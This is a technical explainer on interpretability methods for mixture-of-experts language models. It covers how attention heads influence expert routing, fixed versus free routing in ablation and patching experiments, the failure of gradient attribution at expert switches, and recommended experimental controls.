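An experimenter could answer part of the question without any training by repeating the John-and-Mary test on Qwen2.5-1.5B and removing the outputs of heads 6 to 11 in layer 0 one at a time. If removing one head causes most of the damage, the model depends on a single query head. If the damage appears only when several are removed together, the reported count of one came from treating the group as a single unit. The matching test in Pythia-1.4B would be to remove the six most important heads in one layer together and count that as a single ablation.

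## How a head's output passes through the router and the experts

Sharing keys and values changes what happens inside an attention layer, while expert routing changes what happens to the heads' outputs afterwards.

### The expert layer step by step

Let $\tilde x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after the heads of a layer have added their outputs. The expert layer then works as follows:

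1. It normalises the stream to $m_i = \gamma \odot \tilde x_i / \rho$, where $\rho$ is the root mean square of $\tilde x_i$ and $\gamma$ is a vector of learned gains, multiplied in coordinate by coordinate.
2. The router holds one vector $w_n$ for each expert and computes the score $s_n = w_n^\top m_i$.
3. The $k$ experts with the highest scores form the selected set $S$.
4. A softmax over the selected scores gives the weights $p_n = e^{s_n} / \sum_{l \in S} e^{s_l}$. All other experts have weight zero.
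5. Each selected expert applies its own feed-forward network $E_n$ to $m_i$, and the layer adds the weighted sum $\sum_{n \in S} p_n E_n(m_i)$ to the stream.

Suppose a layer has four experts, selects two, and the scores are 2.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 0.8. Experts 1 and 3 run, with weights 0.69 and 0.31.

Some models apply the softmax to all experts before selecting among them, as *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. The weights in the example would then be 0.51 and 0.23. Unless the model rescales these weights to sum to one, the layer's output shrinks whenever more of the probability goes to the unselected experts.

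Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token, so a head can affect them only by changing their input. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSeekMoE, which has two shared experts per layer and 64 routed ones, six of which run on each token. Models with shared experts still need the routed ones. When Li, Wang and colleagues left only the shared expert running in Qwen1.5-MoE, the correct answer to a factual question was among the model's top ten predictions 3% of the time. Adding the highest-scoring routed expert raised this to 82%, close to the full model's 85%.

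### What still holds for heads

In the usual design, routing applies only to the feed-forward part. Every head runs on every token with the same four matrices, so the formulas for the QK and OV circuits stay the same. So do composition scores between two heads, since they leave out the feed-forward layers in any model.

Layer outputs still add up in the residual stream, so direct logit attribution works as before if the final normalisation is held fixed, whichever experts run later. The normalisation itself depends on those experts, as it does on every component. With it fixed, each expert's direct contribution to the logit of token $y$ is $p_n\, u_y^\top E_n(m_i)$.

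A head affects the router only through the residual stream. *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026) describes an exception, an experimental router that receives recent attention weights as an additional input. In such a model, a head's attention pattern could affect the choice of experts even if the head's output did not.

### What changes on the way through the experts

In a dense model, the path from a head through a feed-forward layer to a later head passes through one nonlinear function. This function is the same for every token, and a small change in its input produces a small change in its output. An expert layer has a different function for each selection of experts.

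The layer's output also jumps by $p\,(E_b - E_a)$ when expert $b$ replaces expert $a$, where $p$ is the weight they share because their scores are equal at that point. Gradients don't reflect this jump.

Two prompts in a patching experiment may therefore use different functions even before the experimenter changes anything. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the token "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" in a small model with 1,024 experts per layer. The experts used for the two tokens overlapped by only 14% in each of the first two layers measured, as two sets of four do when they share one member. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) found a similar difference in the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, where a colon in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a clock time had different top experts in 26 of 32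 layers. A pair of prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum probably overlaps more, because the words play the same role, but an experimenter has to check.

A head thus acts on the next expert layer in two ways, by changing what the experts receive and by changing which experts run and with what weights. Let $p$ be the list of weights for all experts, with zeros for those not selected, and let $F_p(m)$ be the layer's output for input $m$ with these weights. If removing a head changes $m$ to $m'$ and $p$ to $p'$, the layer's output changes by

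$$F_p(m) - F_{p'}(m') = \underbrace{F_p(m) - F_p(m')}_{\text{different input}} + \underbrace{F_p(m') - F_{p'}(m')}_{\text{different routing}} .$$

The split isn't unique. Changing the routing before the input can give different shares, because the new experts may respond more or less strongly to the change in input than the old ones.

Routing alone can determine what a model writes. Athmaram and colleagues tested its effect without changing the input. They recorded which expert most often ranked first in each layer for colons in clock times. They then added a fixed bonus to these experts' scores while the model processed type annotations and wrote its continuation. At each steered layer, the bonus changes only the routing, though later layers also receive a different stream because of the earlier changes. The share of digits in the model's output rose from 9% to 79%. When random experts received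 the bonus instead, the share was 2%.

However, the bonus was much stronger than a head's normal effect. In a similar experiment with experts typical of religious words, it raised the favoured expert's weight to about 0.96, while an expert that ranks first without a bonus has a weight of about 0.42. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the model gave religious words 3.45 times their usual probability. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect vanished. A head that barely lifts an expert over the selection threshold gives it the smallest weight among the selected experts, so most switches caused by a single head probably matter less than these experiments suggest.

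How much the lower-ranked experts matter depends on the model. Chaudhari and colleagues found that DeepSeekMoE's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only about 5% when one routed expert ran instead of six. They also report a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 between the stream with one expert's output and the stream with all six, but this is weaker evidence because both vectors contain the same residual stream. OLMoE, which runs eight of 64 experts and has no shared ones, depends far more on its lower-ranked experts. Li, Wang and colleagues found that with a single expert running, the right answer was among its top ten predictions less than 20% of the time, compared with 83% normally.

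### Splitting a router score by head

The router's scores are linear in $m_i$, so they split in the same way as logits. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, record $\rho$ on the original run and use the same value for every part of the stream. Writing $e_i$ for the token embedding, $o_i^h$ for the output of head $h$ and $f_i^l$ for the output of expert layer $l$, this gives

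$$s_n = \frac{(\gamma \odot w_n)^\top}{\rho} \Big( e_i + \sum_{h} o_i^h + \sum_{l} f_i^l \Big),$$

where the sums run over everything that has written to the stream so far, including the heads of the current layer. This is direct logit attribution with a router vector in place of an unembedding vector, so a head's share splits further by source token in the same way. Grouped-query attention causes no difficulty, since each query head still has its own output.

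The scores in the four-expert example could arise like this:

| Source of the score | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and earlier layers | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Other heads in this layer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Head A | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **2.4** | **1.2** | **1.6** | **0.8** |
| Total without head A | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

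Experts 1 and 3 run with head A, but removing the head replaces expert 3 with expert 2. An expert's routing margin is the difference between its score and the score it has to beat. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) use this margin in *RouterInterp* to find out what drives a selection. Expert 3 has a margin of 0.4 over expert 2, and head A contributes 0.9 to it, 0.5 by raising expert 3's score and 0.4 by lowering expert 2's. A head that added 5 to every expert's score would not change the selection or the weights, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

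Suppose a later head reads one direction of the stream, and experts 1, 2 and 3 write 1, −2 and 4 in that direction regardless of what head A does. The layer writes about 1.9 in this direction when head A is present and about −0.1 when it is absent. All of the difference comes from routing. Head A may write nothing in that direction itself, so its composition score with the later head can be zero.

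Holding $\rho$ fixed causes less error here than it did for normalised keys, because the router scores all experts on the same vector. Removing head A changes $\rho$, but this multiplies all the scores by the same positive number and so keeps their order. If $\rho$ fell by 5%, the weight of expert 1 in the last row would rise from 0.62 to 0.63, and the same two experts would run. The order can change if the router adds a fixed bias to each expert's score, because the biases don't scale with $\rho$.

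The split still covers only direct contributions. If head A were in an earlier layer, removing it would also change the outputs of the layers in between, and so their rows in the table.

A layer's router cannot read all of a head's output. The 32 router vectors in a layer of gpt-oss-20b span at most 32 of the residual stream's 2,880 dimensions. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) therefore divide the stream into a part that the router can read and a perpendicular part that it cannot. A head that writes only to the unreadable part changes what the experts in that layer receive, but not which of them run. It may well affect the next layer's router, which reads different dimensions. Classifiers that Ye and colleagues trained on the unreadable part predicted the *following* layer's top expert with about 65–75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the readable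 part. But the unreadable part has far more dimensions, so one would expect it to contain more information about almost anything.

### How much heads contribute to routing in practice

Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the split to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8×7B, using short passages of web text. They measured a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across experts, which is zero if the component adds the same amount to every expert's score.

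In all four models, the outputs of earlier expert layers usually influenced later routing more than the outputs of attention layers did, except at the bottom of the network. In OLMoE, for instance, attention had the stronger influence on the routers of the first four layers. An attention layer's influence was generally largest on nearby routers and faded with distance, while some expert layers influenced routing many layers later. Much of this long-range influence came from a few experts. Removing the contribution of expert 9 in OLMoE's layer 1 from later router scores changed the ranking of the selected experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than removing that of any other expert in layer 1.

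They suggest that expert outputs last longer because they are larger and add new directions to the residual stream, while heads mostly move what is already there. Size can't be the whole explanation, because they also found that a large output doesn't necessarily have high variance across experts.

On the John-and-Mary task in OLMoE, the researchers used path patching to find the name movers, then examined what each head contributed to the last router's scores while attending to the right name. The name movers spread the scores across experts more than idle heads did. A head that copies a name into the output therefore also pushes the router towards some experts and away from others. But the variance doesn't show whether this changed which experts were selected, since that depends on the margin.

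### Suppressing one head in Qwen1.5-MoE

Li, Wang and colleagues report a much larger effect of attention. They suppressed head 12 in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE on factual questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" The model selects the four experts with the highest gate probabilities, and the average of those four probabilities fell by 54%. The mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer (the average of scores of 1 when it is the model's first choice, 1/2 when it is the second, and so on) fell by 29%.

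Both results can be true, as the table for head A shows. Across the four experts, the contributions of the embedding and earlier layers have a variance of 0.43, compared with 0.12 for head A. Earlier layers have more influence by this measure, but head A's contribution still determines which expert takes second place. An average over ordinary text and all heads is weak evidence about one head chosen for its importance to one kind of question.

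The two studies also measure different things. Suppressing a head changes everything after it, including the outputs of the experts that process its information, whereas the split credits those outputs to the expert layer. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem among experts. In OLMoE, expert 14 in layer 4 has a strong direct influence on later routers, but that influence disappears if expert 9 in layer 1 outputs nothing. The split would similarly miss the effect a head has by supplying an influential expert with its input. The two results also come from different networks, since Qwen1.5-MoE was not among the four models.

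The 54% figure needs some caution, because gate probability can fall without changing which experts are selected. If the same four experts still score highest, they all still run, but with less weight. Li, Wang and colleagues do not report how often the selection changed, or what suppressing another head in the same layer would do.

With the head suppressed, forcing expert 59 in layer 20 to run "recovered 85% of the original" score. Read literally, the score rose from 71% to 85% of its normal value, so forcing the expert reversed about half of the drop. But the paper also finds that blocking this expert in the intact model lowers the score for capital cities only from 0.71 to 0.68. Other experts may take over when it is missing, or forcing it may help for reasons unrelated to the head. Forcing it in the intact model, and forcing a random expert after suppressing the head, would help distinguish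 between these explanations.

The third piece of evidence uses gradients to trace expert activations back to heads, but it can't be right as stated. Its example is a route from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, and information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones. The suppression result, the most useful of the three, makes it likely that a single head can strongly affect routing, but it doesn't establish how much of the lost accuracy came from the change in routing.

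### Whether an expert can serve as a node with one function

Circuit diagrams usually label each component with a single function, such as "previous-token head" or "name mover". An expert seems a natural candidate for such a label because it runs only on some tokens. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether an expert has a single function.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts are specialists in narrow tasks. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it wrote most strongly to the stream, along with the tokens that its output favoured there, and had a language model describe its role in a sentence. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A second language model then used the description to decide which of 20 new passages had activated the expert. Most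 experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a third model had F1 scores above 0.8. (F1 combines the share of correct detections with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

Lasy and colleagues conclude instead that an expert serves several unrelated purposes. For example, one expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and to herbs and spices. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break the residual stream into many features that are easier to interpret. They then used gradients of the routing margin to find the 20 features that contributed most to the selection of each expert, and sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if it had a single coherent purpose, and into about 17 if features were assigned at random. The features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b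 and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE.

They suggest two reasons why training might produce this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also rewards the router for spreading tokens evenly, and since most of a passage is about one topic, that topic's tokens have to go to many different experts.

The method may exaggerate the variety somewhat, because it assigns each feature to only one expert. Each token in gpt-oss-20b goes to four experts, so one feature can help select several of them. If the method assigns closely related features to different experts, each expert's list looks more mixed than it is. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between one cluster and eleven.

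The high scores in *The Expert Strikes Back* depend partly on its test. Lasy and colleagues point out that half of the test passages were positive examples, so a scorer that always answered "active" would get 0.67. The positive examples also came from passages where the expert was most active. In Lasy and colleagues' own test, only 15% of the passages were positive, and these were not restricted to the strongest activations. Always answering "active" would score 0.26 on this test. Descriptions made by Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, while descriptions that listed many separate features scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively.

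Herbst and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions predict an expert's effect on the output. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room" for an expert described as completing idioms. In most cases, the expert ranked first or in the top eight in its layer by direct logit attribution to that word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was outside the top eight 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an expert chosen at random. The useful evidence is the difference between the two kinds of sentence and how often the expert ranked first. It shows that many experts behave as described on suitable text, but it doesn't rule out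 that they also do other things.

The two studies are compatible if an expert does one recognisable thing where it writes most strongly and other things elsewhere. Even then, "closes LaTeX brackets" would be a poor label for that expert in a circuit that does something else. Li, Wang and colleagues report a milder example, in which expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE ranks among the five most important routed experts for birthplaces, for capital cities and for national languages.

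Ye and colleagues propose using a token's path as the unit of analysis. The path is the sequence of top experts the token passes through over several layers. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with identical paths through layers 8 to 16 formed coherent groups, such as words for exhibitions in English and Chinese. With 32 experts and nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so it isn't surprising that tokens with the same path have something in common. Athmaram and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-30B-A3B along the path for religion mainly raised the probability of religious words. Steering along the path for nature also made religious words more likely, and made words about nature slightly less likely.

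For circuit analysis, it is safer to label what an expert does on the prompts under study. In the John-and-Mary task, a researcher could record which experts run at the last position, measure how much each contributes directly to the logits of the two names, and find which heads raised the experts' router scores above the selection threshold. An expert node then needs two kinds of incoming edge from a head, one for the expert's router score and one for its input. The label would apply only to that task, unless the expert turned out to do the same thing on ordinary text. Researchers who want units with a more general meaning have to look inside the expert, for example with a transcoder.

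## Measuring a head's effect when the selected experts change

Removing or patching a head can make later routers choose different experts. An experimenter can allow these changes or keep the original experts, and the same head may look important in one case and irrelevant in the other.

### Why a small change can make the output jump

When top-k selection replaces one expert with another, the layer's output jumps because the dropped expert still had considerable weight. If the layer ran all of its experts, an expert's contribution would shrink gradually as its score fell.

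The simplest case is a layer with two experts that runs only the one with the higher score. Expert 1 scores 2.00 and expert 2 scores 1.95, so the margin is 0.05. An earlier head contributes 0.10 of expert 1's score and none of expert 2's. Expert 1 adds 3.0 to the logit of the right answer, while expert 2 would add −0.9 on the same input. The head also slightly improves the input, so without the head either expert would add 0.1 less. In this example, the head affects the answer in no other way.

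Removing the head lowers expert 1's score to 1.90, so the router selects expert 2 instead. The layer's contribution falls from 3.0 to −1.0, a drop of 4.0.

Let $t$ be the fraction of the head's output that has been removed. Expert 1 runs until $t = 0.5$ and contributes $3.0 - 0.1t$. After that, expert 2 runs and contributes $-0.9 - 0.1t$. The slope is −0.1 on both sides of the switch, so attribution patching, which uses the gradient, predicts a drop of 0.1, or 2.5% of the real drop of 4.0. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction adds nothing because the second derivative is zero. The other 3.9 comes from the jump at $t = 0.5$.

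### Fixed routing and free routing

Under free routing, the experimenter changes the head's output and lets every later router choose again. Under fixed routing, the later layers keep the experts that they selected on a recorded run, usually the original one. Let $M(a, S)$ be the measured output when the head writes $a$ and the later layers use the selections $S$. If the experimenter replaces $a$ with $a'$, and the model left to itself would then select $S'$, the two effects are

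$$\Delta_{\text{free}} = M(a, S) - M(a', S'), \qquad \Delta_{\text{fixed}} = M(a, S) - M(a', S).$$

In the two-expert example, the four possible combinations give these contributions to the right answer's logit:

| | Expert 1 runs | Expert 2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Head present | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| Head removed | 2.9 | −1.0 |

The free-routing effect is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, and the fixed-routing effect is 3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1.

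Free routing shows how the model would behave without the head, which an engineer needs to know before deleting it. Fixed routing measures how much the head contributes through the experts that the model used on this text. This contribution is closer to what an arrow in a circuit diagram usually means.

Neither result is the single correct measure of the head's effect. The free-routing result of 4.0 is weak evidence that the head carries the answer, because any component that moved the margin by more than 0.05 in the same direction would cause about the same drop. The fixed-routing result of 0.1 poorly predicts what happens when the head is removed. It also comes from a state that the model would never enter on its own, in which expert 1 runs although the router scores expert 2 higher.

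Subtracting one effect from the other gives 3.9 for the switch. In general, the switch's share depends on whether the input or the routing changes first, but here both orders give 3.9. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (Gu, 2026) uses a four-run design to divide up the damage from simulated rounding of OLMoE's stored keys and values to four bits. The rounding made some tokens switch experts, and these switches accounted for about 31% of the damage when the rest of the computation also used the rounded values.

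An experimenter who fixes the routing must also decide whether to fix the experts' routing weights or only which experts are selected. If the weights can change, a head can still shift weight from one selected expert to another. In OLMoE, which doesn't rescale the selected weights to sum to one, a head can also change the size of the layer's output. Athmaram and colleagues encountered this problem when they repeated their clock-time experiment on OLMoE. Their bonus raised the total weight of the selected experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the model wrote no more digits than before. When they scaled the weights back to their normal total, the share of digits rose from 4% to 28%.

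Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes fixing the selection by storing the indices of the selected experts on the original run and substituting them on every later run, while the routing weights vary freely. If the experimenter removes a head at every position, the substitution has to cover every position and every expert layer after the head, including the one in the head's own layer.

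When removing a head, an experimenter can also choose whether to freeze the attention weights in later layers or let them change. Pattern-preserving ablation freezes them by recording all attention weights on a normal run, then reusing the recorded weights in later layers after the head is removed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) found similar results with and without freezing. The same may not hold for routing, because attention weights change smoothly and expert selections don't.

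### What fixing the selection does to gradient estimates

Nguyen tested the effect on Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from an empty input to the real one. The scores should sum to the total change in the output. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that attribution patching is the same method with a single step.

On OLMoE, the scores did not sum to the total change. When the routers reselected experts at every step, the unexplained part was 56% of the total change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200 (medians over 60 questions). With the selections fixed, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Still, for 91% of the predicted tokens, deleting input tokens in order of their scores did more damage than deleting them in random order, so a gradient method can find important inputs in a mixture-of-experts model even when the sizes of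 its estimates are wrong.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed which experts were used in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts in each layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which selects 8 of 128. At the last token of each of 158 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, they replaced one selected expert with an unselected one, in one, two or three layers in the second half of the network. They measured the change in the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest competitor.

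Xu and colleagues compared these measured effects with predictions from gradients. Their main baseline was Zhang and Wang's second-order method with five steps. For 24 of the questions, Xu and colleagues ran 32 combinations of two or three replacements twice, once letting the other layers select experts freely and once keeping those layers' selections fixed. The routing weights could change in both cases.

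| | Qwen3.6, free | Qwen3.6, fixed | Gemma 4, free | Gemma 4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size of the effect (logits) | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Mean error of the baseline (logits) | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
| Share of the five largest effects that the baseline found | 63% | 100% | 78% | 98% |

Fixing the expert selections in later layers almost eliminated the baseline's error, while the mean effect kept 91% of its size in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma 4. The baseline thus predicted sizeable effects very well when these selections were fixed. Under free routing, at least one later layer changed its selection in 92% of the combinations on Qwen3.6 and 84% on Gemma 4.

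The 91% and 93% are averages, and switches can still make a large difference to a given intervention. The fixed and free effects of the same intervention differed by an average of 0.058 logits in Qwen3.6, more than half the mean effect, and 0.123 in Gemma 4, nearly a third of the mean effect. Some effects must have grown or changed sign while others shrank. These differences are almost the same size as the baseline's errors under free routing, so the gradients were apparently predicting the fixed-routing effect, even though the routers selected experts again at every step.

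Using more steps barely helped. On a subset of the combinations, going from five steps to twenty left Qwen3.6's error at 0.0569 and reduced Gemma 4's only from 0.1152 to 0.1134. Xu and colleagues explain this by splitting the total change along the path into slopes and jumps:

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt \;+\; \sum_j \big[\, f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-) \,\big],$$

where the $\tau_j$ are the points at which the selection switches. More samples give a better estimate of the integral, but they tell us nothing about the sum. In the two-expert example, the first half of the samples describe expert 1 and the second half describe expert 2, and every one of them gives a slope of −0.1. A thousand samples would still predict a drop of 0.1.

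### Estimating the effect of the switches

Xu and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the jumps from the model's own experts:

1. On the original run, they record the router scores and the outputs of the candidate experts, including those that the router did not select. They also compute derivatives that link a change in one layer's output to the scores of later routers and to the answer.
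2. For each intervention, they predict the new scores at the next router, apply the model's own selection rule, and use the recorded outputs to work out the effect of any switch. They carry this effect forward to the routers after it.
3. They repeat the calculation with the later selections fixed and subtract the result. The difference is the estimated effect of letting the experts switch.
4. They add this difference to a one-step second-order estimate.

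In the two-expert example, the predicted scores are 1.90 and 1.95, so expert 2 replaces expert 1. The recorded outputs give a change of −0.9 − 3.0 = −3.9, and the gradient contributes another −0.1. This prediction is exact only because both experts respond to the head in the same way. In a real model, changing the input would shift the experts' outputs by different amounts.

Over all 158 questions, the correction reduced the baseline's error by 60–63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22–47% on Gemma 4, depending on the benchmark. It raised the share of the five largest effects found from 63% to 79% on Qwen3.6 and from 78% to 83% on Gemma 4, where the gain was about as large as its standard error. These results come from 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier measurements with the 16-bit format that many researchers use to save memory, the correction reduced the error by only about 6% and 14%.

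The correction also takes longer than the experiment it replaces. For Qwen3.6, preparing one question took 67 seconds and the second-order estimates for 32 combinations took another 44, while running all 32 directly took 2.3 seconds. The direct runs were fast partly because they could reuse the computation before the edited layers. Even so, measuring these effects directly is better than estimating them. For now, the study is more useful as an explanation of why gradients fail than as a method.

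### What is known about heads

Xu and colleagues replaced experts rather than heads, so the split into slopes and jumps extends to heads by argument alone. The argument requires only that the output varies smoothly between switches of experts, whichever component the experimenter changes. If removing a head causes a switch that affects the answer, gradients will miss that part of the effect, and using more steps won't recover it.

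The size of the error doesn't carry over to other cases. Removing a head in an early layer at every position affects many more routing decisions than replacing an expert near the end of the network at one position. But many heads have small outputs, which may rarely change which experts are selected. Holding the selection fixed might also leave a larger error than the tiny one in the table, because softmax saturation affects patches that change a later head's attention, whether or not the model has experts.

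Few studies have tested this effect directly. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) patched the outputs of whole attention layers in small transformers trained on arithmetic, some of which had expert layers. At most positions, patching attention changed the predicted token more often than patching the feed-forward part did. Because the patches covered whole attention layers, the experiment can't show how any single head affected the routing.

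The closest test of a single head appears to be by Li, Wang and colleagues, who suppressed head 12 in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE and saw the score for correct answers fall by 29%. They left the later routers free to select different experts. Repeating the test with the original experts fixed would show how much of the damage depends on those changes in selection. If the score still fell by nearly 29%, the changes would hardly matter for this head, but if it fell by only 2%, they would account for almost all the damage, and it would be premature to say that the head carries facts about capital cities.

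### Whether a switch passes on information

Patching a head from one prompt into another can switch several experts and change the answer. When this happens, the new experts do not necessarily pass on whatever distinguishes the two prompts, even if the routing clearly reflects that difference.

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, tested this on nine mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and both gpt-oss models. They used 290 pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. In each pair, one solution was correct up to a certain step and the other made its first error there. The model had to judge whether that step was correct.

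Du and colleagues used router scores to predict whether a step was correct. In the eight models they tested this way, a simple classifier trained on the scores could tell a wrong step from a right one 80–88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

They then replaced the router scores on one solution with scores recorded on another, and let the model use the new scores to select and weight its experts. When they replaced the scores in every expert layer and throughout the step, the judgments shifted in all nine models, and by more than after a random change of the same size. Swapping scores between the two solutions in a pair moved each judgment, on average, towards the judgment of the other solution.

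General disruption would produce this result even if the router scores did not transmit the verdict. Suppose the model's preference for "incorrect" is −2 on the right step and +2 on the wrong one. If the swap only disrupts the model and brings both values to 0, each has moved two units towards the other's original value.

Du and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They kept the receiving solution the same and took the scores from two donor solutions to a different problem, one correct and one incorrect. If the scores carry information about correctness, the incorrect donor should push the judgment further towards "incorrect" than the correct donor does. When they replaced the scores in a single layer, the two donors had indistinguishable effects in all nine models. When they replaced the scores in all layers, only gpt-oss-20b showed a clear difference. The judgment of gpt-oss-120b shifted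 more overall than that of gpt-oss-20b, but the shift didn't depend on whether the donor was correct.

The test is sensitive enough to detect such a dependence. When Du and colleagues replaced the residual stream after one expert layer instead, the wrong donor had the stronger effect in eight of the nine models. The comparison is uneven, since the stream contains far more than the router scores, and in OLMoE much of the difference reflected surface features of the text.

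*Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. It compared runs of the same model with and without a worked demonstration in the prompt, and separated the change in routing, meaning the weights given to the experts, from the change in the experts' inputs and outputs. In three models answering medical questions, patching in the full routing change moved the output less than half as far as the demonstration did. Random noise of the same size had largely the same effect. By contrast, the effect of the change in inputs and outputs depended strongly on its direction.

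These findings seem to conflict with those of Athmaram and colleagues, in whose experiments it clearly mattered which experts ran. They made Qwen3-30B-A3B write digits by giving a bonus to experts typical of clock times. They also built a path for religion from Chinese tokens, and steering along it made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as steering along a random path did. Experts that matched the religious ones in frequency of use or in output size had much weaker effects.

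The strength of the intervention probably explains much of the difference. Du and colleagues copied scores that a model had produced on real text, while the bonus gave the favoured expert more than twice the weight of a normal top expert. Routers may well also separate topic and format more sharply than correctness. When Athmaram and colleagues removed one of the religious experts at a token where the model had selected it by itself, the result was inconclusive: the probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than after removing a comparable expert, with a confidence interval from −0.62 to 0.04. Forcing an expert to run shows what it can do, but not what it contributes when a head's output leads the router to select it.

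Their results also show that the effect on the next token can be a poor guide to the effect on the text. Steering towards money made words about money 3.6 times as likely as a random path did, yet they remained about 1% of what the model wrote. But steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits from 9% to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%, because each digit makes another one more likely. A single switch at the right moment can therefore have a lasting effect, which a researcher who measures only one logit would miss.

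For a head in the John-and-Mary task, the equivalent of the two-donor test would be to patch the head's output from a prompt whose answer is "Mary" and from one whose answer is "John" separately into the same third prompt. If both patches shift the preference between the names by the same amount, the head's output disrupts the model without favouring either name.

### Tracing the effect to one expert

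If a head's effect depends on the output of a particular expert layer, the researcher may want to know which expert is responsible. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) show how to test this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, such as the name of a road, which weakened the model's preference for the right answer. They then restored one expert layer's output at the last token, or only one expert's contribution to that output.

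In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole output of layer 44 raised the preference by 0.90 logits. Restoring only expert 69's part raised it by 0.46, while restoring another active expert's part in the same layer raised it by about 0.06 on average. Using expert 69's output from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the expert contributed something specific to the fact.

In Mixtral 8×7B, the same procedure failed to single out an expert. The selected expert restored less than others in its layer, but the pair of experts that ran on the clean prompt restored more than other pairs. A successful patch to a whole expert layer therefore doesn't imply that one expert is responsible.

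Lu and colleagues call these fixed-routing effects. To isolate an expert's contribution, they remove its output without rescaling the other weights or letting the router pick a replacement. The results show what the expert contributed when it ran, but not how the model would have performed without it.

### Controls for patching heads under routing

Running a head patch under both conditions gives more information than either alone:

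| Effect with fixed routing | Effect with free routing | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large | About the same | The head acts mainly through the original experts |
| Small | Large | The effect depends on a switch, which may or may not pass on information |
| Large | Small | The newly selected experts make up for the loss |
| Small | Small | The head matters little here, or other heads take over |

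These readings hold only if the experiment has ruled out simpler explanations. A study of heads in a mixture-of-experts model should therefore:

- Change each head's output before it reaches the output matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's final output. At that point every slice contains contributions from all heads, so the code removed a mixture instead of one head.
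- Record the router scores and selected experts in both runs, at every later layer and position. Without this log, nobody can tell whether a switch took place or how close the call was.
- Patch each head with its own recorded output. This should change nothing. If experts switch anyway, the cause is rounding or a bug.
- Report the effect under fixed and free routing, and state which run supplied the fixed selections and whether the weights could change.
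- Apply a random change of the same size to the head, and patch randomly chosen heads as well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* draws an equal number of heads from outside its circuit and patches them at the same positions. Under routing, the random heads should come from the same layers, so that they face the same later routers.
- Use donor prompts that differ in the property under study and in as little else as possible, and keep the receiving prompt the same.
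- Show the spread of the effects, and separate the prompts on which experts switched from those on which they didn't. In the last layer of OLMoE, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight selected experts. The median loss rose by less than 0.02, but for the worst 5% of tokens it rose by more than 2.6. An average would describe neither group.

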